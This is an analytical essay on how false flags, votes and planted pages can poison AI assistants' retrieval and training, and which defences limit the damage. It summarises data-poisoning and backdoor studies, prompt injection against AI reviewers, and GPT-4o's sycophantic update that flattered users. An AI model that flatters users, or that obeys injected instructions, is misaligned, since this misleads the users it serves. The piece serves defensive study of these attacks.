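In *FLAIR*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that already uses ratings to decide which documents an internal Microsoft assistant reads. The assistant serves thousands of engineers. When an engineer rates an answer, FLAIR stores the rating with the question and the documents behind the answer. When somebody later asks a similar question, FLAIR averages the stored ratings for each document, giving more weight to ratings from closely matching questions, and drops any document with a negative average.

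The team tested this on 228 past questions whose answers engineers had rated one or two stars. When FLAIR used the ratings, it retrieved almost entirely different documents. This is good evidence that negative feedback can change which documents an assistant retrieves, but the researchers couldn't check whether the new documents were better because nobody knew the right ones for those questions.

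A few false ratings could have a large effect because users rarely leave feedback. For two Microsoft products, only 2.4% and 4.4% of interactions had any. In the tests for one of these products, FLAIR kept only the six most recent ratings per document, so six false ones could have replaced every honest rating. For each passage, FLAIR also writes five questions that the passage answers and counts them as positive ratings. This offers some protection, but if all the questions matched equally well, six negative ratings would outweigh the five positive ones.

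Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did not test dishonest ratings. The assistant's users were Microsoft's own engineers, who have less reason to cheat than strangers on a public service and are easier to identify.

FLAIR largely avoids the smoke alarm problem because a rating counts only for similar questions. When FLAIR required a close match, ratings hardly changed the documents retrieved for unrelated questions. With looser matching, they began to interfere with those results. An operator could limit the damage from false flags in the same way by storing each flag with its question, but an honest flag would then protect fewer users.

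It is also unclear whether later feedback would correct a false penalty. In *When to Forget* (2026), a simulated AI agent chose stored memories by how well they had worked before. The scores corrected themselves because the agent used overrated memories more often, so they failed more often and their scores fell. The study did not test deliberately skewed feedback.

That kind of correction works best for pages the system rates too highly. In the five-page example, the assistant no longer reads A or B, so users don't see them and can't report that they were accurate. Ordinary use of the assistant wouldn't restore their scores unless the operator sometimes shows low-scoring pages or reviews the flags.

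### When the model's sources disagree

Once the assistant is reading C, P and Q, its answer depends on how the model handles a disagreement between one accurate page and two planted ones. Knowing the source of each page can help the model choose between them. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. The models favoured facts attributed to a government body over those from a newspaper, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Even when they could say that the question couldn't be answered, most usually chose a side.

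So if C is a government page and P is a blog post, the model may well favor C. But Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse this preference, so P and Q together are more dangerous than either one alone. The researchers reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% with extra training, but this somewhat weakened the models' preference for credible sources.

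Even splitting the same words into more records can shift a model toward one answer. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models 160 words of evidence for one side, either as a single record or split into four. Splitting it raised the probability of that side's answer, relative to the opposing answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points. The probability still rose when the researchers controlled for the number of records and their layout.

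They also tried four differently written pages from one invented marketing campaign. With these pages, the effect varied by model and sometimes reversed, so a second planted page doesn't always add influence. An assistant could count related pages as one source, but Liu, Zhou and Wang point out that the text alone can't always show whether two pages share an origin.

Asking the model which page persuaded it may not help much. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) compares how models answered a question after reading two conflicting paragraphs with how they judged a paragraph's persuasiveness when asked directly. There was little correlation between the paragraphs they called persuasive and the ones their answers followed.

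An attack can also do harm when the planted claim doesn't appear in the answer. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026), researchers planted six passages that supported the same false answer in different words. In between 47% and 66% of responses, the model either declined to answer or gave an answer that was neither correct nor the planted one. If a user asks about the thin cord and the assistant says that sources disagree, the cord maker has weakened a clear safety warning.

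### From votes to training

Feedback can also reach the model through training. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) attacked research versions of two code-writing assistants. The first retrieved examples from earlier user feedback, and false examples made it suggest dangerous commands. The second kept training on feedback, and a small number of false samples taught it to produce insecure code and advertisements. In both cases, users could submit their own corrected code, which gave the attacker much more control than a flag or a vote would.

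*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested a weaker attacker, who can write questions and vote on answers but can't write the answers. The researchers worded questions so that a model would sometimes give a false answer and sometimes a true one, and then upvoted the false answers. They mixed these votes with ordinary feedback and trained the model on all of it.

They did this with Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows how often the trained model gave the false or insecure answer.

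| Subject | Poisoned examples | Type of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 200 of 2,000 | Two choices | 51–65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean ones | Two choices | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% |
| Invented animals and false news | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Open-ended | Almost no change |
| False facts, preliminary test | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% |

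The financial news result is the most worrying for an operator. About 1% of the examples were poisoned, yet the model chose the false headline in 73% of cases. The researchers suggest that ordinary feedback did little to counter the attack because most of it concerned other subjects. If so, an operator can't rely on many honest votes about recipes and homework to offset false ones about extension cords.

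The multiple-choice questions had only two options, however, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% shows that the model stopped rejecting the claim, but not that it came to believe it. Even 65% is a fairly modest preference for the false answer. The 34% baseline for financial news also shows that the model was unsure about those questions before the attack.

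The false facts barely spread to answers to open questions, the kind people usually ask an assistant. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had almost no effect on answers about invented animals or financial news. When half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false facts appeared in only 16% of answers. When the researchers instead put false answers about an invented animal directly into the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. An attacker who can only vote therefore has much less influence than one who can write training examples.

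Insecure code was an exception, possibly because the model could already write it and only had to become more likely to do so. The cord maker's claim may be similar. A model's training data probably includes both good and bad advice about extension cords, so votes might change which advice it gives more easily than they could teach it about a new animal, though nobody has tested this.

The effect also depends on the training method. When Hillel and colleagues used DPO, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the effect fell to about 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones. They checked some results on a second open model of similar size but did not test the attack on a commercial system. Companies may filter votes or limit how much each account contributes, but outsiders can't see how well any such measures work.

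These experiments also used votes on answers. A flag on a source doesn't give the model a false answer to learn, so an attack using flags couldn't work in quite the same way. The closer risk is to a program that learns from flags which sources to distrust, such as the slop detector that Kagi plans to train partly on user reports. As with the spam filters trained on volunteers' labels, coordinated false flags would do far more harm than scattered ones.

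### Why more honest data may not dilute an attack

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for one kind of attack, a fixed number of false examples stayed effective as the training data grew. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

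The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, when the researchers taught models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. This result and the financial news one give operators good reason to count suspicious examples instead of assuming that a small share of the total is harmless.

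Souly and colleagues' result doesn't show that 250 false flags could corrupt a commercial assistant. In their experiments, the attacker wrote the poisoned text and the model learned to respond to a distinctive trigger phrase. Clean data rarely contains such a phrase, so it doesn't contradict what the model learned. By contrast, if an attacker flagged a popular safety page, many ordinary users might still give good ratings to answers based on it. An obscure page might have no honest feedback to contradict the attacker.

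The researchers also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their attacks. They did not test whether the attacks introduced during initial training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### When honest votes made ChatGPT worse

User feedback can change a commercial model in unwanted ways even without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions.

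According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that users can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

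The episode shows that OpenAI had let users' votes affect everyone's answers and had misjudged the result. The tests before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The episode doesn't show how much the votes contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. It also doesn't show that a small group could steer ChatGPT, because the votes came from ordinary users in general.

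### Which route is easier to notice and undo?

False flags could affect rankings much sooner than they could affect a trained model. A new trust score can change the next answer as soon as the operator applies it, while votes used for training have no effect until the operator trains and releases an update. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, so an attacker might have waited weeks or months for a result. With faster ranking updates, attackers can also ask the assistant the same question again sooner and add more flags if the answer hasn't changed.

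Rankings are also easier to repair. An operator that has kept every flag can remove the false ones and recalculate the scores. Lu and colleagues' system records each change on a public blockchain, along with the question behind it. This proves that somebody asked the question, but not that the feedback was honest. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) proposes a similar system in which expert committees score documents. The paper states that a high score shows the committee's approval, not the document's truth, and its security guarantees assume that enough participants are honest. The operator still has to work out which flags were false, and people who have already acted on a bad answer may never see the correction.

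An operator can undo a change in training by returning to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. That also removed whatever improvements the update contained. To remove only the effect of the false votes, an operator would have to identify them and retrain the model.

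An operator investigating a ranking attack can look for a burst of flags and repeat the search with the old scores. An attack is harder for outsiders to detect because the pages ChatGPT retrieves vary from one run to the next even without one. The owner of page A could easily mistake an attack for this normal variation.

False votes are harder to find after training. In the tests by Hillel and colleagues, scores on a general knowledge benchmark barely moved while the model learned to prefer false statements. OpenAI's own tests missed a change that affected conversations on every subject, and the company recognised the problem only after two days of monitoring following the release, which included user feedback. A false claim about one brand of extension cord would appear only when somebody asked about it, so the operator would have to think to test for it.

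## Which defences limit the damage, and what do they cost?

False flags change an assistant's answers only if the operator acts on them. The most direct defence is therefore to check a flagged page before lowering its trust score. Few operators could do that for every flag, so they may also need to limit the effect of unchecked flags and build an assistant that handles bad pages better when they get through.

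### Reviewing pages before acting

In a review queue like SlopStop's, flags only affect which pages reviewers check first. If the cord maker's 200 accounts all flagged the safety agency's page, reviewers would just check it sooner and clear it.

The main drawback is the labour required. At the invented rates used earlier, users send 290 flags for every 100,000 sources they open. If they opened a million sources a day, the operator would receive 2,900 flags a day, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would keep about 60 people busy full time. Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*, a white paper about a commercial spam filter, describes expert supervision as resistant to false reports but slow and impossible to scale up.

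An operator can reduce the work by reviewing each page once, however many flags it has, and by starting with the pages that could do most harm:

priority = chance the page is bad × answers it is likely to reach × harm if it is wrong

Reviewers would then check bad advice about heaters before a false hot dog ranking. Attackers could still waste reviewers' time. If each of the cord maker's accounts flagged ten different pages a day, the operator would need about 42 more reviewers, and genuine complaints would wait longer. Limiting how many pages an account can flag each day would help, as would refusing to reopen a cleared page without new evidence.

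Reviewers also disagree, as Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers often did, so whether a site is penalised could depend on who reviews it. Requiring two independent reviewers for a serious penalty would reduce this risk but double the cost. The operator could also hide the number of flags from reviewers, so that 200 identical complaints don't sway them. Mixing unflagged pages into the queue would show how often reviewers condemn pages that nobody has complained about.

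An AI reviewer would be much cheaper, but an attacker could put instructions for it in the page it reads, which is called prompt injection. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of attack by adding one passage with such instructions to the ten that a model read before answering a question. Without a defence, two small open models gave the attacker's answer in 66–100% of cases. Those models date from 2023 and were answering questions rather than reviewing pages, so the figures don't show how often a current model would fail as a reviewer.

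Telling newer models to be suspicious of sources does little to reduce their use of manipulated pages. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on pages that attackers had rewritten to attract citations. A standing instruction to scrutinise possibly manipulated sources reduced the models' reliance on the rewritten page only from 50% of answers to 47%. GPT-5.5 improved more, from 45% to 36%, but it also used far fewer of the honest pages. The rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals, so a reviewer looking for false statements would have missed the manipulation.

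An AI reviewer is therefore safer when it collects evidence from other sites than when it judges a page by its text alone. The operator can also restrict it to filling in a fixed form, so that a successful prompt injection can change only one verdict.

### Capping the effect of unreviewed flags

The operator can limit how far flags lower a page's trust score until somebody reviews the page. In the five-page example, halving the trust of accurate pages A and B let planted pages P and Q into the three pages the assistant reads. The table shows what happens if unreviewed flags can lower a page's trust by at most 10%.

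| Page | Relevance | Score if attackers flag A and B | Score if attackers flag A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (accurate) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| B (accurate) | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| C (accurate) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| P (planted) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Q (planted) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If the attackers flag only A and B, the assistant still reads the three accurate pages. But if they flag C as well, P gets into the top three. That is still a better result than halving the trust of all three pages, which would have let in both P and Q.

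An accurate page stays above a planted one only if:

cap < 1 − (relevance of planted page ÷ relevance of accurate page)

For C and P, that is 1 − 0.75 ÷ 0.80, or 6.25%. No single cap protects every page, because the attacker may be able to plant a page that is almost as relevant as the accurate one, or more relevant.

A cap limits honest flags just as much. If P had a relevance of 0.95, it would start in first place, and a 10% cut would lower its score only to 0.855. The assistant would keep reading it until a reviewer reached the case. A low cap therefore makes sense only if reviews are reasonably quick.

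The cap also has to apply to the combined effect of all unreviewed flags. If the operator allowed another 10% cut every week, attackers could halve a page's trust in seven weeks. Rescaling the scores afterwards, as Lu and colleagues' system does, could also undo the cap.

### Making accounts expensive

Attackers often need many accounts, so an operator can try to make each one harder to create. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that a system with no trusted authority to vouch for identities can't rule out Sybil accounts, meaning many accounts run by one person, under realistic conditions. The system can require every account to prove it has some resource, such as computing power, but somebody with ten times the minimum can pass as ten people.

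The operator of an assistant could verify users' identities itself by checking passports, but that would put off many honest users, exclude people without documents and create a sensitive database. Most services use a weaker check, such as requiring a phone number, which makes each account cost money to create but doesn't prove who owns it.

Selvam and colleagues estimated that price for Community Notes. Their model gives the cost of pushing one note over X's threshold:

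C = *c*<sub>m</sub> + *n*<sub>v</sub> × *n*<sub>a</sub> × *c*<sub>a</sub> + *n*<sub>v</sub> × *c*<sub>v</sub>

- *c*<sub>m</sub> is the cost of training a model to predict how X's formula will score notes. It is close to zero, because X publishes the data and the computing is cheap.
- *n*<sub>v</sub> is the number of ratings the attack needs, here ten.
- *n*<sub>a</sub> is the number of accounts needed for each rating that counts. It is one if anybody can rate any note.
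- *c*<sub>a</sub> is the cost of an account, about $3 a month for a prepaid phone plan.
- *c*<sub>v</sub> is the cost of casting a rating, about $0.05 for ten seconds' work at California's minimum wage.

The total is 0 + 10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50, nearly all of it for the phone plans.

This estimate is probably too low for a first attack. It counts one month of phone service, although X requires accounts to be six months old. It also leaves out the ratings that establish each account's position, which numbered 100 per account in the researchers' simulation. Paying for six months of service and 1,000 extra ratings would bring the total to about $230, which is still very little for a company or a political campaign. An attacker could spread that cost over several notes by reusing the accounts, but X looks for accounts that vote alike and would then be more likely to find them.

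An attack on a plain flag count could be cheaper, because the accounts don't need positions. In the earlier invented example, an attacker needed about 180 false flags a month to make a good site look bad if an assistant cited it a million times a month. With one account per flag and the same prices, that would cost $549. For a site cited 10,000 times a month, two flags were enough, which would cost $6.10. Phone checks therefore protect obscure sites much less than popular ones, even though obscure sites need the protection most.

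### Counting only the people the operator asks

Random sampling raises the cost of an attack without requiring more proof from honest users. If only ratings from a random 1% of users count, an attacker who wants ten counted ratings needs about 1,000 accounts on average. In the model, this raises *n*<sub>a</sub> from 1 to 100 and the cost of the attack from $30.50 to about $3,000.

X uses a form of this that still counts unrequested ratings. Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also asks some of them for ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. It then recalculates each note's score from the requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X doesn't show the note. Selvam and colleagues don't report what share of contributors X asks or how many attacks the check has stopped, so the hundredfold increase applies to the 1% example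 rather than to X's system. As they describe it, the check can keep a bad note from appearing, but it doesn't restore a good note that attackers have voted down.

Sampling works less well if few honest people reply. Suppose attackers own 1% of accounts and always reply, while only 5% of honest users do. For every 100 people invited, the operator would get one reply from an attacker and about five from honest users, so attackers would supply 17% of the ratings. The operator could reduce the attackers' share by paying people to reply or by counting only accounts with a long history of ordinary use.

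The operator would also have to interrupt people to ask for ratings. At a 5% response rate, ten ratings of one page would take 200 invitations, and each person who accepted would have to read a page they hadn't chosen. That is reasonable for a disputed page that an assistant cites thousands of times a month, but not for every flagged page.

### Giving more weight to reliable reporters

An operator can also learn whose flags to trust. Cloudmark describes using this approach in a spam filter that then protected about 180 million people. It began with a few hand-picked reporters, and everybody else started with a trust level of zero. New reporters earn a little trust when they are among the first to report a message that highly trusted people also report. They lose trust when they disagree with the trusted majority, and they lose it faster than they gain it.

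Cloudmark's filter blocks a message once enough trusted people have reported it, and unblocks it within seconds if enough of them object. Some newsletters kept switching between blocked and unblocked because trusted people disagreed about them. Cloudmark began to mark these messages as "contested" and left the decision to other filters. An assistant's operator could do the same with a disputed newspaper instead of assuming that more votes will settle every disagreement.

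Attackers most often tried to unblock their own mail before sending it widely. They first had to earn trust by reporting other people's spam correctly for a long time, and they lost that trust once the majority disagreed with them. Cloudmark calls the damage from one or a few such accounts negligible, but its white paper is also marketing and gives no error rates.

The method suits email because very many people receive the same message. If only ten people a month open a cited page, there may be no trusted reporter among them to contradict an attacker. Agreement with the majority also stops being a good test once there are enough attackers to decide the verdicts, as in Truong and colleagues' simulation.

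*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes a reputation system that provably limits the net harm a fixed number of fake accounts can do. Each rater's reputation caps how far their rating can move a recommendation. When the person who received the recommendation later rates the item, the system checks whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse, and raises or lowers the rater's reputation to match. New accounts start with very little influence. An attacker can do harm only by using up that small amount or whatever the account has earned by being helpful.

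The guarantee covers only the net effect of an attacker's ratings. An attacker could gain influence through many helpful ratings of trivial pages, then use it on one page about electrical safety. The prediction errors might balance out, but the harm from that page would still outweigh the good done by the helpful ratings. The guarantee also depends on honest feedback from the person receiving the recommendation. An operator judging sources for everybody would need a substitute for that feedback, probably reviewers' verdicts.

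The drawback is that the system ignores much of what honest newcomers say. In the worst case, any recommender that resists *n* fake raters must discard about log *n* information from each genuine rater, according to a summary of later work by Resnick and Sami published by IGERT, an American research training programme.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose a new account's influence starts at 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the system must resist, and can at most double with each useful rating. To resist 1,000 fake accounts, an honest newcomer would have to give about ten useful ratings before reaching full influence. Resisting a million would take about 20.

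Most people would never accumulate ten useful ratings by flagging sources. Suppose somebody reads ten answers a day, each with seven citations, and opens one citation in a hundred. At the invented rates used earlier, that person would correctly flag a bad source about once every four years and would need nearly 40 years to reach ten. Reputation is therefore more practical for a small group of frequent reporters, or for a panel that rates test pages whose quality the operator already knows.

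### Limiting each account's influence

Another approach caps each account's effect at a small, fixed amount, without needing to learn which accounts to trust. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) calls a voting system resilient if removing one voter changes any item's score by less than a set amount, *L*. *F* malicious voters can then move a score by no more than *F* × *L*.

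An ordinary average fails this test, and so does the median, which people often recommend because extreme votes don't distort it much. If a page has no other ratings, one attacker's rating is both the average and the median. The researchers' alternative chooses the score *z* that gives the lowest value of:

*z*² ÷ (2*L*) + the sum of the distances between *z* and each rating

The first part pulls the score towards zero, and the second pulls it towards the ratings. Suppose 0 means normal trust, −1 means no trust, and *L* is 0.01. If ten accounts rate a page −1 and nobody else rates it, its score falls only to −0.1. If ten other readers also rate the page, and all give it 0, the score stays at 0. A flag button records no ratings of 0 to offset the attack, which is another reason to ask satisfied readers for ratings.

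The limit applies to accounts rather than people, so 100 fake accounts could still lower an otherwise unrated page to −1. The operator would need the overall cap as well. The limit also reduces the effect of honest users, so three people who correctly flag an obscure scam would lower its score by only 0.03.

Allouah and colleagues also built a full voting system that recovers voters' shared preferences even if each voter rates only a few items and some are harsher than others. To guarantee this, they assume that voters agree about the items, every pair of voters has rated some of the same items, and each item has enough ratings. People who flag web pages will rarely meet those conditions. Recovering the view of a mere majority would be much closer to what an operator would want, but the researchers conjecture that no resilient system can always do this.

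A few trusted ratings can help even when most raters are dishonest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied a case in which only some raters are reliable and the rest can collude in any way. The reliable raters roughly agree, so they form a large group with similar ratings. If 20% of raters are reliable, at most five separate groups can be that large. The system's manager rates a few randomly chosen items to find out which group agrees with those ratings.

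When fewer than half the raters are honest, the manager's own ratings are essential. Without them, attackers could copy the honest group's pattern of ratings but apply it to different items, and the two groups would look equally consistent.

The manager's workload doesn't grow with the number of raters or items, provided those grow together. It depends on β, the share of items the manager wants to select as the best, and ε, the error the manager will accept:

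- ratings per rater: proportional to 1 ÷ (βα³ε⁴)
- ratings by the manager: roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (βε²)

This result is encouraging but far from a practical design. If α is 0.2, β is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the first expression comes to 2.5 million ratings per person. The true number could be higher or lower, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor, and Steinhardt and colleagues say their figure for raters is probably not the best possible. They also assume that honest raters make independent mistakes, which fails if many people have read the same false rumour. Finally, they assume that the manager assigns items at random, whereas users with a flag button choose what to flag. The more useful lesson for an operator is that a few hundred careful checks of randomly chosen pages can show which group of raters to trust.

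### Making the assistant harder to mislead

The assistant can compare pages before it answers, which may make some flags unnecessary. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG, a method in which the model first answers from each page separately, so a planted page can corrupt only its own answer. One version counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, so each page can add at most one to any keyword's count. The model then writes a final answer from the keywords that appear often enough.

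RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rate to 15% or less when one of the ten passages was malicious. The researchers also proved that it would answer 26–38% of short questions correctly whatever the malicious passage contained. It might answer others correctly under attack too, but the method couldn't guarantee this. Without an attack, it answered 53–71% correctly.

The guarantee holds only if useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones. The method also needs a separate model call for each page or small group of pages, and the keyword version loses details that appear in only one source. In a test of writing short biographies, the method lowered one model's score from 78 to 65 out of 100, even without an attack.

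*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reduces this loss. It also gets an answer from each page separately, then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It looks for the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives the main model the full text of those pages. If two sets are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages. For ten pages, this takes ten model calls and up to 45 comparisons before the final answer.

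The table compares the two methods using GPT-4o-mini and ten pages, one of which contains injected instructions during an attack. Accuracy is for short news questions, and biographies are scored out of 100.

| Method | News, no attack | News, top page attacked | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, top page attacked | Biographies, lowest page attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 81 | 66 | 10 |
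| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 80 | 78 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all the original quality when there was no attack. According to its main theorem, the chance of selecting a malicious page becomes very small as the number of retrieved pages grows, if attackers control no more than a fifth of them and the contradiction checker's error rates are low enough. With a perfect checker, the defence would work as long as attackers controlled fewer than half the pages.

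It also matters when the assistant applies its trust scores. If it compares all five pages about extension cords, A, B and C form a majority, and flags can't change that. But if false flags have already pushed A and B out of the top three, the assistant compares only C, P and Q, and the planted pages win two to one. An operator could choose pages by relevance, compare them, and use trust scores only to break ties. Flags could still decide a tie if the assistant found only A, B, P and Q, and an attacker who lowered the trust scores of A and B would win.

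Agreement between sources can also show which ones are generally reliable. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) had a model answer the same checking questions from each source separately. Their system takes a vote on the answer to each question, gives more weight to sources that agreed with the winning answers, and repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights stabilise.

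In a simulation with nine sources, the method held up as the number of mostly false sources rose from one to seven, while a simple majority vote became much worse once there were more than four. The method can still fail, because a majority that always tells the same lie looks the same as an honest one. The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 based on fact-checkers' verdicts and the researchers' own checks.

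Consulting every source would take too many model calls, so the system consults the most reliable ones first and stops when four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the average number of calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well on specialised subjects, where there are few other sources to check against. The scores also need regular updates, and a good source could suddenly publish false information if somebody hacked it.

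Comparing facts doesn't help against a rewritten page that contains no false statements. Li and colleagues built GEO Defender for this problem. It uses a ranking model trained to place original pages above versions that attackers have optimised for AI assistants. It also gives the main model written lessons from earlier successes and failures to read before it answers.

The defence cut the share of answers that relied on the rewritten page from 50.3% to 6.2% across five models and seven kinds of rewriting. With it, the models used honest pages slightly more, and the quality of their answers hardly changed. It also worked against four kinds of rewriting that the researchers hadn't used to build it. They built it from only 36 examples and tested it on 616, each with one rewritten page among ten. They didn't test it against an attacker who had studied it and written pages to get around it.

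GEO Defender also penalises a style of writing that honest publishers use. If a safety agency hired a consultant to add statistics and clearer citations to an accurate page, the ranking model could treat that page like a manipulated one, and the agency would need some way to object.

These methods reduce the need for flags most when several independent, accurate pages answer the question and the planted page contradicts them. They help much less when there is only one page, as with the hot dog ranking, or when most of the pages are planted, as may have happened with the bicycle brand. They may also miss a brand name added to an otherwise accurate article, because the addition contradicts nothing. A user who knows the industry might recognise these pages and explain what is wrong. But false flags also do the most damage on subjects with few good pages, so the user's report needs evidence and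 a review.

### Notice, appeal and expiry

Some attacks will get past all these defences, and the affected site's owner is often most likely to notice. An operator should therefore message the owner when it lowers the site's trust score, instead of relying on a dashboard like the one where the Freedom of the Press Foundation missed the false requests against its article. The message should identify the page, the complaint and the evidence, but not who flagged it.

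Notices also help spammers. If the operator notifies the cord maker that page P has been found, the cord maker can move the text to a new domain the same day. The operator could delay notices in clear cases of fraud, but this would also delay them for any innocent site it had wrongly classed as fraudulent.

Appeals need a reviewer who didn't make the original decision, and evidence the site's owner didn't create. In the Hotmail case, Microsoft allegedly unblocked spam because of votes the spammers had created themselves. Every appeal takes review time, and spammers can appeal as often as honest publishers. An operator could guarantee each site one full appeal and require new evidence for any further ones.

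Penalties based on unreviewed flags should also fade over time. If their effect halved every 30 days, a 10% cut would shrink to 1.25% after 90 days unless new flags arrived. This would repair the damage from an attack that nobody noticed, but an unreviewed bad page would recover just as quickly. Reviewed decisions can last longer, with a date for checking them again, since a site may change owners or correct its mistakes.

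### How much to publish

Public records have exposed several of the known attacks, but they also make new ones easier. Selvam and colleagues see no way to make X's scores much harder to predict without giving up some of the openness that made their own research possible. X's 48-hour delay helps a little, because attackers have to predict the scores of new notes instead of looking them up.

Some defences work almost as well when attackers know how they work. Xiang and colleagues' guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole method and the user's question. A random sample is also hard to manipulate if nobody can predict who will be in it. By contrast, a search for accounts that vote alike works better if attackers don't know how much similarity will trigger it. An operator could therefore publish its rules, decisions and reasons while keeping its detection thresholds and current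 trust scores private.

Deciding what to publish about the people who send flags is harder. X shows contributors under automatically generated aliases, partly to protect them from retaliation. But if somebody uses the same alias to flag pages about their illness, their employer and their local politics, others may be able to identify them. Using a new alias for every flag would prevent this, but it would also hide the kind of pattern that led Indicator to the five British accounts.
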